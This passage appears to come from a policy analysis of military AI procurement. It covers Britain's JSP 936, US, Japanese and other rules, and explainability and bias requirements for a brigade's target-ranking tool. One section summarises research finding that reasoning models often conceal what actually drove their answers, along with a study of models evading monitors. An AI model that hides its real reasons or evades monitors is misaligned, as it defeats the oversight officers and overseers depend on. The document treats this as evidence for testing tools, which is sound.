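The act for fiscal 2027 could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reports. Its bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and operational test authority. According to National Law Review, only the Senate's bill included this command. Congress had not agreed on a final act in early October 2026, so buyers could not yet cite the proposed rules as law, though suppliers could prepare for them.

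### Britain's JSP 936

Britain put its rules into a single directive, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 2 was to follow with guidance. In Part 1, "must" marks a compulsory action, while "should" marks good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can.

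The ministry gives object-detection software, AI in C2 applications and decision-support tools as examples of what JSP 936 covers. The directive does not cover low-risk office software or public search engines. If the brigade were British, the directive would apply to its ranking tool as soon as someone saw that AI might be useful, whether or not lawyers classed the tool as a weapon.

Several of the compulsory requirements concern human control. The project team must state how people will be involved and who is responsible in each context where the brigade plans to use the tool. It must review this if the context changes, for example if the brigade links the tool to its artillery. The team must also analyse which functions fall to people and which to the AI, so that people stay in control of the system's effects and accountable for them.

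Some of the most practical measures are only recommended. When AI advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information, which would show how much the operator depends on the AI. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output further. Both steps would help an officer who doubted the AI's output, but a team short of analysts could probably omit the expert's checks and still comply.

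Every project must begin with an ethical risk assessment, and each use of AI receives a rating that combines how likely harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who approves the use:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary or, by exception, ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
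| Moderate or minor | The organisation in charge of the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry bases this decision on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This approach is common in risk management, but it is a problem for decision support because the main safeguard is often the officer who reviews the output. A team that assumes the brigade's officers will catch most wrong entries can rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision inside the Army. If the assumption is wrong, the tool may have needed more senior approval. Projects that use AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means physical force, get special attention, but the ministry does not specify whether a tool that ranks targets for artillery is one of them.

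Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that every AI project has proper ethical assurance and that staff identify and manage the risks when they trade an ethical safeguard for military effectiveness. The organisation's executive board then sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement with evidence that auditors can check. The Pentagon has no equivalent yearly statement for its tenets. But a single Responsible AI Senior Officer may be responsible for many projects, and can know most of them only from reports.

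When the AI comes from abroad, the officer must also be satisfied, personally or through delegates, that it meets British policy. That could be hard with an American platform whose supplier will not share its training data. The ministry warns that its teams may need to build extra capacity for assurance when a supplier's evidence falls short.

JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, so it applies to companies only through their contracts. Teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product that merits the necessary confidence. A supplier that builds on outside software, as most do, must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The sources of the training and test data must also be documented.

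The directive is weaker on what happens after delivery. Contracts "should consider" through-life support, including access to data, algorithms and models, and should settle who owns these. The brigade would need some of this access to find out why an update had moved ambulances up the list. Since the ministry only recommends including access, a team in a hurry could leave it out, and the supplier would have little reason to provide it later for free.

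JSP 936 has no waiver like the American one. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the directive, but must assess and manage the extra risk. Even then, the ministry must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. Tailoring makes a team explain how it will deal with the gap, but many small decisions of this kind attract less notice than one waiver from a deputy secretary.

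The ministry also concedes in its cover note that the directive is an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This is probably more honest than claiming that dozens of existing projects could change immediately, but it makes the word "must" harder to interpret, because a compulsory requirement may in practice mean a plan to meet it later. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 text is due for review by November 2026.

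### Japan, India and Australia

Japan applies its main check during development. In June 2025, its defence ministry issued a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending broadly on how the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. A high-risk project then goes through a legal and policy review and a technical review. In the first, the ministry will reject a fully autonomous lethal weapon that works without human involvement. The second assesses the project against requirements that include human responsibility and operators' understanding of the system.

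Japan's process has an advantage over a check just before fielding because it reviews a system while engineers can still change the design. It suits the purchase of a finished product less well, because the supplier has already made most of the design choices. A separate tool that only recommends targets might also count as low risk if reviewers look at destructive power alone.

India's armed forces have had a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI since October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human control is not one of them. An evaluator could presumably examine an operator's powers under safety and security, but a supplier who reads only the headings would not learn that the buyer expects the operator to be able to override the system.

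Australia's best-known document on the subject is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report by the country's defence scientists. It offers tools, including a checklist and a risk matrix, that a project team can use with its contractors. But the report is technical advice, not government policy, so a supplier has to follow it only if a contract requires it.

### Turning the rules into conditions for bidders

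Goussac and Boulanin argue that purchasing is a good point at which to apply such rules, because it comes before anyone uses the system. They see military procurement as a way both to supply forces with what they need and to carry out the state's legal and political commitments. A ministry that treats these purposes as a choice between speed and principle may remove the steps that protect those commitments. The pressure for speed is understandable, because the traditional process can take decades. The US Air Force's F-35 programme, for example, began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011.

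They suggest that faster methods could also serve the commitments. A ministry that buys software in short, repeated stages can name a responsible official at each stage and refuse to go on to the next. If it works closely with suppliers, it can find out earlier whether AI suits the problem. So far this is more a proposal than a finding, because there is little evidence of actual practice. Even GAO, which can question officials directly, covered only ten projects in its survey.

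Goussac and Boulanin also want each state to publish what it expects of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. Neither JSP 936 nor the American principles set figures for error rates or confidence thresholds. A single error rate for all military AI would be hard to set, because a rate that is tolerable in a supply forecast could be disastrous in a target list. A ministry could still publish figures for a narrower class, such as tools that identify vehicles from drone video.

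Once a buyer has its requirements, it must decide what happens to a bidder that fails one. Under an exclusion criterion, the bidder is out, however good the rest of the offer. Under a weighted award criterion, it loses points but can make them up elsewhere. (European procurement law usually reserves the word "exclusion" for faults of the company, such as a conviction for corruption, and calls a fixed demand on the product a technical specification. The effect on a product that fails is much the same.)

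Suppose the brigade gives performance 50 percent of the marks, price 40 percent and explainability 10 percent. One product is fast and cheap, but officers cannot find out why it ranks a vehicle first. It scores 90 for performance, 85 for price and 10 for explainability, for a weighted total of 80. A rival scores 80, 75 and 90, for a total of 79. The brigade would have to buy the opaque product. If it required a score of at least 50 for explainability, the rival would win. Doubling the weight of explainability could also change the result, but an even cheaper opaque product could then win.

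Features that officers need to meet their legal duties should therefore be exclusion criteria. For the brigade, these might include access to the evidence behind each entry and the power to reject it. Points are better for qualities that vary by degree, such as how quickly the tool brings up a new image. A buyer can also set a minimum and award points above it, which gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum.

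If the brigade sets too many exclusion criteria, it may receive no valid bids, or bids only from large companies that can afford the paperwork. If it sets a criterion that it cannot measure, such as "adequate human control", a losing bidder can dispute the result and an evaluator can pass almost any bidder. A minimum requirement works only if the buyer has a test for it and is willing to reject a product that fails.

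Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 shows that a government can enforce its priorities through both selection criteria and contract terms. The ability to deliver new models within 30 days is a primary criterion in choosing a vendor, and a company that refuses to allow "any lawful use" cannot accept the standard contract. The memorandum sets no comparable condition for human control. An American purchasing office could still add a minimum requirement, such as that officers catch at least 27 of 30 planted errors, but it would have to defend that choice to superiors who have asked for speed.

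## What does an explainability requirement ask for, and can it be met?

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. If the brigade's specification said only "the tool must be explainable", a supplier could offer a document on how engineers built the model, a reason for each vehicle's rank, a confidence score, or a log for investigators to read after a bad strike. An officer with two minutes to judge a lorry needs the reason and perhaps the confidence score. A lawyer reviewing the tool before it enters service needs the document, and a board of inquiry needs the log. A product can provide only one of these, so the buyer has to specify which it wants.

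### What the official wording requires

Under JSP 936's "Understanding" principle, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The UK Ministry of Defence makes some supporting steps compulsory. A project team must identify who deals with the AI and work out how much each group needs to understand. Every model for real-world use must come with enough information for people to weigh the risk of using it. But the ministry only recommends that this information cover the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, and that models explain their outputs and give measures of uncertainty that users can follow. A British supplier could therefore deliver a thorough data sheet, give no reason for any single ranking, and still comply.

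The ministry is cautious because it accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be "difficult or impossible". It concludes that the system should be judged by how well it performs, which testing can establish.

Under the American principle, "traceable", relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It applies to both combat and non-combat uses, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. The Department of Defense reaffirmed the principle in 2021. Like the compulsory British steps, it mainly concerns the system as a whole.

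For weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, also requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this clause was new and connects it to deep learning, whose neural networks are often opaque. The odd phrase "explainable by" seems to mean that trained staff can explain the technology, which they could do in general terms without knowing why it selected a particular target.

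The directive also told two offices to turn the department's ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". One of them, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has since changed its name and website on the president's orders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want it to publish more, as it used to. Until it does, suppliers may struggle to find out what counts as meeting the principle.

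The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sets two explainability requirements. Operators should be able to learn the system's behaviour and limits, with measures to stop them relying on it too much. Reviewers must later be able to verify the developers' choice of algorithms and data. Neither requirement expressly calls for an explanation of an individual output, but an appendix lists software that can provide one, along with documentation templates and a tool that attaches a confidence score to each prediction. The Japan Times reports that the guideline's effectiveness will depend partly on how much proprietary data companies disclose.

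All three governments ask for documentation, but none of these clauses firmly requires what the targeting officer needs most. They also do not mention a log of each recommendation and what the officer did with it.

Recent American rules show that a buyer can ask for more. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff templates for AI contracts in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the templates let an office choose transparency requirements and tell vendors what documents to provide. They are meant to keep language models "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the White House memo behind them does not bind national security systems. Still, under that memo a reseller may have to reveal the hidden instructions and filters it has added to another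 company's model, information a military headquarters would also want.

A separate instruction that took effect in September requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI that helps write code, but the brigade could adopt a similar requirement for AI that ranks targets.

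### What software can show the officer

Suppose the brigade's tool classes a lorry at the edge of a village as a rocket launcher and puts it at the top of its list. The vehicle is actually a crane lorry with its arm folded down, and the officer has to find that out from the screen.

The simplest explanation is a model that a person can read. The ranking could use a table that gives 40 points for a launcher, 20 for moving towards the front in the past hour, and 15 for a position within range of the brigade. The officer can add up the score and see that most of it comes from the word "launcher". Rudin (2019) argued for models like this wherever lives are at stake, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in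 places. She also thought that readable models often lose little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful categories.

Nobody has a scoring table that recognises launchers in drone video, because pixels are not meaningful categories. The detector will therefore be a neural network, whatever the specification requires. But the brigade can insist on readable rules for ranking what it detects, which would at least limit the opacity to the detection step.

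To explain an opaque model, engineers often use feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

If the average vehicle scores 30 and the lorry scores 90, the screen might divide the 60-point difference into 40 for the lorry's shape, 15 for its movement and 5 for its location. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a common method for calculating these shares. For each input, SHAP averages how much the score changes when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. In practice, software estimates this average because the number of combinations doubles with each additional input.

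Attribution shows the officer what influenced the model, in this case the shape of the lorry, but not that the shape belongs to a crane. It can also mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that based decisions on race, yet two popular attribution methods credited the decisions to harmless inputs. The researchers did this deliberately, but their result means that a supplier's reassuring chart proves little unless the buyer can test the model behind it.

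A saliency map is the equivalent for images, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values inside networks with random ones. Some mapping methods still produced much the same pictures, apparently because they were picking out edges. Such a map would outline the lorry even if the detector had learned nothing about launchers. Other methods passed the check, so a specification that asks for a saliency map should also name this check.

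Counterfactuals describe what would have changed the result, such as "without the long object on its back, this vehicle would rank 46th". This is more useful to the officer because it shows what to check again. Evaluators can also test it by editing the input and running the model. But a model usually has many counterfactuals for each output, and someone has to choose which to display. A list of changes that lower a vehicle's rank would also help the enemy, and the British ministry requires teams to consider security when they provide such insights.

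The tool may also display a confidence figure, such as 82 percent. This is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 82 of every 100 vehicles labelled as launchers at that confidence really are launchers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were often overconfident and that a simple rescaling corrected much of the error. The correction works best on data similar to the data used to fit it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration got worse as images differed more from the training data. If a detector was calibrated on summer footage, its confidence figures may be most misleading when snow first arrives.

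*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performed in different conditions. A good card might include a warning that the detector often confuses launchers with cranes. The card would be the cheapest safeguard in this example, provided that somebody put the warning on the officer's screen.

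A log should let investigators reconstruct what the tool received, what it displayed and what the officer did, but it does not help the officer while they are using the tool. It may not show why the tool produced its output. The British Ministry of Defence concedes that engineers often cannot trace a requirement through to the inner workings of a machine-learning model, as they can with ordinary software. Investigators also cannot rerun the model if the supplier has replaced it and kept no copy.

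### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write the officer a fluent paragraph on why the lorry ranks first, but the paragraph may not describe what produced the ranking, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" on new questions, and justified it with arguments that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, so the paper is mostly of historical interest.

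Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seemed to offer better explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its working 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In a headquarters, the hint might be a note in the file that a senior officer already suspects the village. The tool could base its answer on that note but cite only the lorry's shape in its working.

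Contrived hints may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models ordinary questions, such as whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered both questions the same way and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this in 13 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The brigade could run a version of this test by asking whether the lorry should rank above a certain tank and, separately, whether the tank should rank above the lorry.

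Written reasoning also seems more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues set tasks hard enough that the models had to work through them in writing, and found that the models had trouble hiding what they were doing. This is encouraging for complex planning, but less so for a nomination that the model could make without written reasoning and justify afterwards.

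All the models in these experiments are more than a year old, so the brigade cannot assume that their rates apply to the tool it buys. It needs to measure that tool's rates. Until it has, it should treat a generated reason as an unverified claim and require the tool to link each statement to an image or report that the officer can open.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people make better decisions. An early experiment was encouraging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its results, but only 3 did after also seeing which parts of the images it had used.

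Those students had technical training and were judging a model, much as an evaluator does before a purchase. Explanations have helped less when people use a model to make one decision after another. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), online workers judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further and made the workers more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

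Readable models have similar problems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people in several experiments to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model calculated its price were better than others at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual flat. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. This suggests that a table of points may not be enough for someone to spot the crane.

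Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation let people verify the route quickly, they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. An average across so many tasks can hide benefits in some of them, such as the mazes, but it gives a buyer no reason to assume a benefit.

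Military research partly supports this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, which Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). The programme's teams tested about 12,700 people, most of them online and unsupervised. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make it worse.

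An older study tested a task closer to command and control. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had volunteers choose between two plans that software had drawn up for a group of unmanned vehicles. The software's preferred plan was sometimes the worse one. Volunteers chose better when the screen showed the software's reasoning and its uncertainty, and they took no longer. None of them was a serving targeting officer, though, and public experiments on such officers are rare.

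The experiments suggest that the brigade's screen should show the newest image of the lorry, enlarged and with its time of capture, so that the officer can check the model's answer. A chart of contributions describes the model, which is the engineers' concern. The image may be an "explanation" only in a loose sense, but it is the one most likely to reveal a crane.

### Reliability or reasons

If explanations often fail to help, a buyer could reasonably spend its money on testing instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) defended this view for medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs because trials showed that they worked, even when no one knew how. Similarly, a gunner who could not describe a radar's signal processing still trusts it if it has passed its trials. Requiring explanations might also exclude the more accurate product, which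 could lead to more civilian deaths.

That argument works well for the decision to buy a tool but less well for the decision to fire. Suppose testing shows that 95 percent of the vehicles the tool labels as launchers are launchers. On a list of 200, about ten labels will be wrong, and the figure can't be used to identify which ones. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to the specific lorry about to be attacked. An officer who hit the crane and cited the 95 percent figure would have shown that the tool was generally accurate, but not that anyone had checked that vehicle.

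Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, bases control primarily on knowledge of the weapon, and counts a user's ignorance of how a system makes decisions as one way control can fail. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's command-and-control centre, stresses that military action has to follow a transparent chain of command, while AI models can become too complex for their own creators to explain. In 2018, Roff and the philosopher David Danks distinguished trust based on predictable behaviour from trust based on understanding a system's dispositions. They thought the first might be enough for simple tools, but not for systems that adapt in the unpredictable conditions of war. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with Britain's defence science laboratory, presents this distinction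 to project teams and connects it to JSP 936.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less if "reasons" means reasons for the attack. To justify firing, the officer needs evidence of what the vehicle is, what it is doing and who is near it. An image, a radar track and a scout's report can supply that evidence even if nobody can explain the network that flagged the vehicle. An opaque tool is then tolerable, much as an informant's hunch is tolerable if the police then find proper evidence.

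This answer fails when the tool's output is the evidence. If software such as Lavender infers from patterns of behaviour that a man is a fighter, an officer may have no image to check. The justification then depends on the inference, and an officer who cannot examine it has only the error rate to rely on. A buyer should set its strictest explainability requirement for tools used this way and be ready to conclude that no product meets it.

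### A requirement that a product can fail

At 14:10, a usable screen in the brigade's tool might show that the newest drone image of the lorry dates from 14:02 and that trees hide part of the vehicle. It might also show that a radar track put the lorry on the village road at 13:50 and that no scout has seen it. The detector rates it 82 percent likely to be a launcher and 11 percent likely to be a crane, and this classification supplies 40 of the lorry's 75 ranking points. The officer asks for a new image, sees a hook and rejects the entry.

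The log should keep the images and reports the tool used, the model version, the scores, what the screen displayed, which items the officer opened, the decision, and the time of each step. An inquiry could then also see whether the officer had approved the strike without opening the image.

A demand for "meaningful explanations" would not get the brigade this product. A bidder could fail the tests below, whose numbers are again invented.

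| What the brigade wants | What evaluators do | The product fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each entry | Open 200 entries | Any entry lacks its sources or the age of the newest one |
| Reasons that match the ranking | Delete the main evidence the tool cites for 100 vehicles and run it again | Fewer than 90 vehicles drop by ten places or more |
| Honest confidence | Check 500 vehicles rated 80 to 90 percent against the truth | Fewer than 75 percent or more than 95 percent of the ratings are right |
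| A usable record | Re-create 20 old nominations from the log | Any score differs from the original |

The second test needs a control, since a vehicle might drop in rank whenever the tool loses any evidence. Evaluators should also delete evidence that the tool did not cite, and the ranks should barely change. A language model that cited the lorry's shape but based its ranking on a senior officer's note would fail this control, because deleting the note would change the rank.

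None of these tests measures whether the officers decide better. To measure that, the brigade could extend its trial of 200 entries with 30 planted errors by showing one group of officers only the evidence and a second group both the evidence and the tool's reasons. If the second group approved more of the planted errors, the brigade should take the reasons off the main screen, even if they were accurate, and keep them for engineers and investigators.

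Evaluators can run all of these explanation tests without source code or training data. This matters because suppliers may object that the tests expose their trade secrets, and JSP 936 requires teams to take intellectual property into account. Evaluators do need an archived copy of each model version, a log in a format they can read and permission to run the tool on altered inputs. The brigade can write all three into the contract.

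## What does bias mitigation mean when the buyer is a military?

Algorithmic bias is systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups, places or situations than on others. If the brigade's tool often mistakes farm lorries for military ones in one district but rarely does so in the next, civilians in the first district run a greater risk of attack. Officers who review the tool's list one entry at a time may never notice this difference, even if the tool shows good evidence for each entry.

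An army wants its software to treat a rocket launcher differently from a bus, so different treatment isn't always bias. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reserves the term for skewed performance that makes a system behave differently, without justification, depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class. A system that classifies only vehicles can still be biased in this sense. If it struggles with old or home-repaired lorries, its mistakes will fall mostly on people who cannot afford new ones.

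### How bias gets into a targeting tool

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to how engineers process data and develop algorithms, and to how people use the system. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bode and Ishmael Bhila similarly find that some bias predates a decision-support tool, some comes from technical choices and some emerges only in use. A buyer who inspects only the training data will therefore miss part of the problem.

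The training data may not represent the place where the army fights. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such a mismatch on satellite images in *WILDS*, a collection of tests of how models perform on data unlike their training data. They trained a model to recognise types of building and land use, then tested it on images from later years. It was right about 53 percent of the time overall but only 32 percent of the time in Africa. Those figures are weak evidence of how well a model would recognise vehicles in drone video, but a buyer who had seen only the average would have badly overestimated this model's performance in Africa.

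Training labels can reflect analysts' earlier suspicions. Suppose analysts marked vehicles as hostile because they had visited a compound already under surveillance. A model trained on those labels will flag other vehicles that visit the compound, and an officer may mistake the result for new evidence. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) quoted a source who had worked with the team that trained the Israeli system of that name. The source said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The Israeli military has described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and outsiders cannot inspect the data.

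Such labels can also reinforce themselves. If the brigade sends its drones where the tool has flagged vehicles, it will find more vehicles there, and the supplier may use the new footage in the next round of training. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this kind of loop with predictive policing software and drug records from Oakland, California. The software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested both groups used drugs at similar rates.

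Proxies are another source of bias. Drone footage cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a model may rely on things that can be measured, such as his apparent age, his sex and his location. Young men near a front line may be more likely than other people to be fighters, but in a besieged town most of them could still be civilians, and neither age nor sex makes anyone a lawful target. Deleting "sex" from the data may not help much, because phone contacts and travel times can reveal it. Location is harder because it often matters militarily. A launcher within range of the brigade matters more than one that is not, so the buyer cannot simply ban location as an input, but it can ask how many vehicles reach the top of the list mainly because of where they are.

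Bias can also appear without any change to the software. If a brigade moves 200 kilometres and the harvest begins, the roads may fill with farm machines that were missing from the detector's training data. The buyer should be able to identify this risk from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed and tested to work. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams that buy civilian robotic systems containing AI to identify how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, and to test for any drop in performance.

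Even sensible engineering can skew a tool. The ministry points out that developers may need to over-represent rare classes in the training data so that the model recognises them later. Suppose launchers appear in half the training images but make up only 1 percent of the vehicles in the field. If the supplier does not correct for this, an on-screen confidence of 82 percent could correspond to a real probability of about 4 percent. Multiplying the odds of 82 to 18 by the field odds of 1 to 99 gives 82 to 1,782.

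### What the official texts ask for

The US Department of Defense's one-sentence "equitable" principle commits it to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". NATO's members promise proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in data sets and in the development and use of AI. The Political Declaration of 2023 contains a similar promise, and Japan's guideline for research and development requires developers to address fairness. None of these documents specifies how much bias a supplier's system may have.

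Britain's JSP 936 is more detailed and requires teams to analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause unintentional harm. Where harm may arise, they must develop ways to monitor and reduce it. They must also identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group. The requirements given to developers must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed across it. A bidder might have to show, for example, how many of its images come from villages, from winter and from each type of sensor.

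The ministry's wording also covers deliberate bias. A team might set the detector to flag doubtful vehicles because the team fears missing a launcher more than raising a false alarm. It would still have to consider the resulting harm and reduce it where appropriate. The American and NATO wording, which concerns only "unintended" bias, does not clearly cover that choice.

Goussac and Boulanin observe that the international and national principles do not specify which kinds of bias they mean. JSP 936 comes closest, listing physical and psychological harm and discrimination against "protected characteristics". In British equality law, these include age, race, religion and sex, but not the district where a person lives. The ministry's list is open-ended, so a careful team would look further, but a hurried team could find that the tool performs equally well on men and women and never compare its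 performance between districts.

The wording is vague because a tool's worst errors depend on where an army uses it, and nobody drafting a declaration for 50 states could list those places in advance. Goussac and Boulanin add that existing test methods are costly and far from comprehensive, and that a purchasing agency will struggle to test a system in every setting where it might serve. They also think the principle implies a balance between fairness and military effectiveness, although the texts do not explain how to strike it. The specification therefore has to define unacceptable bias.

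### Two districts and one tool

Suppose the brigade uses its tool in a northern and a southern district. Each has 10,000 vehicles, of which 1 percent are military. The tool finds 90 percent of the military vehicles in both. Its false-positive rate, meaning the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, is 2 percent in the north and 6 percent in the south, where farmers drive lorries that resemble army ones. (The numbers are invented.)

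| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 100 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Civilian vehicles | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 198 | 594 |
| All vehicles flagged | 288 | 684 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 31% | 13% |

Even in the north, more than two-thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian, because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1. In the south, fewer than one in seven flagged vehicles is military. Officers who learned in the north how much to trust the tool would trust it far too much in the south.

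Testing against an ordinary specification would probably not reveal this. A contract might require a detection rate of at least 90 percent and a false-positive rate of no more than 5 percent. Across both districts, the tool wrongly flags 792 of 19,800 civilian vehicles, or 4 percent, so it would pass. The vendor could also truthfully advertise that it classifies 96 percent of all vehicles correctly.

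To catch the difference, the contract must require separate results for each district and set a limit that applies in each. If the limit were 3 percent, the tool would fail in the south. If the brigade doesn't know where it will fight, or doesn't want to tell a supplier, it could name kinds of place instead, such as farmland at harvest or a town under snow, and run the most sensitive tests on its own footage.

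The contract also has to define the false-positive rate. A supplier could use that term for either the share of flags that are wrong or the number of false alarms per hour of video. In the southern district, the share of flags that are wrong is 87 percent and the contractual figure is 6 percent, for the same tool on the same day. The parties need to agree on who decides whether a vehicle in the test footage was military. If the supplier's labellers made the same mistakes as its detector, the test would count those mistakes as correct answers.

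A small sample can hide the problem. If evaluators test only 50 civilian vehicles from the south, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 6 percent has about a one-in-five chance of producing no more than one false alarm and looking as good as it does in the north. With 500 vehicles, they would expect about 30 false alarms and could place the true rate at roughly 4 to 8 percent. The contract should set a minimum number of test vehicles for each district as well as a maximum false-alarm rate.

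Capping the false-positive rate in each district is safer than demanding equal rates, which the supplier could achieve by making the tool worse in the north. The supplier might meet the cap in the south by setting the detector to flag fewer vehicles there. Suppose this cut the false-positive rate to 2 percent but also cut detection to 70 percent. About 26 percent of the flags would then be right, twice the earlier share, but the tool would miss 30 military vehicles instead of 10, and some of those could be launchers aimed at the brigade or at a town. A commander should decide how to trade false alarms against missed vehicles, so the contract should let the brigade adjust the detector and require the supplier to disclose the false-positive and detection rates at each setting.

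Equal error rates also would not make the flags equally trustworthy. The share of flags that are right depends on how many military vehicles there are to find:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the military share of all vehicles, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. If the south had the north's 90 percent detection rate and 2 percent false-positive rate, but only 20 military vehicles among its 10,000, about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that this conflict is general. When the thing being sought is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect classifier cannot give both groups equal detection rates, equal false-positive rates and equally reliable flags at once.

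A supplier can control its error rates but not the number of enemy vehicles in a district, so it makes sense to set the ceilings on error rates. The screen should also show officers an estimate of how often flags are right in the district they are viewing. That estimate will be rough, because nobody has an exact count of the enemy's vehicles, but an officer who has moved south would at least know to expect more false alarms.

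### "Unbiased AI" in American purchasing

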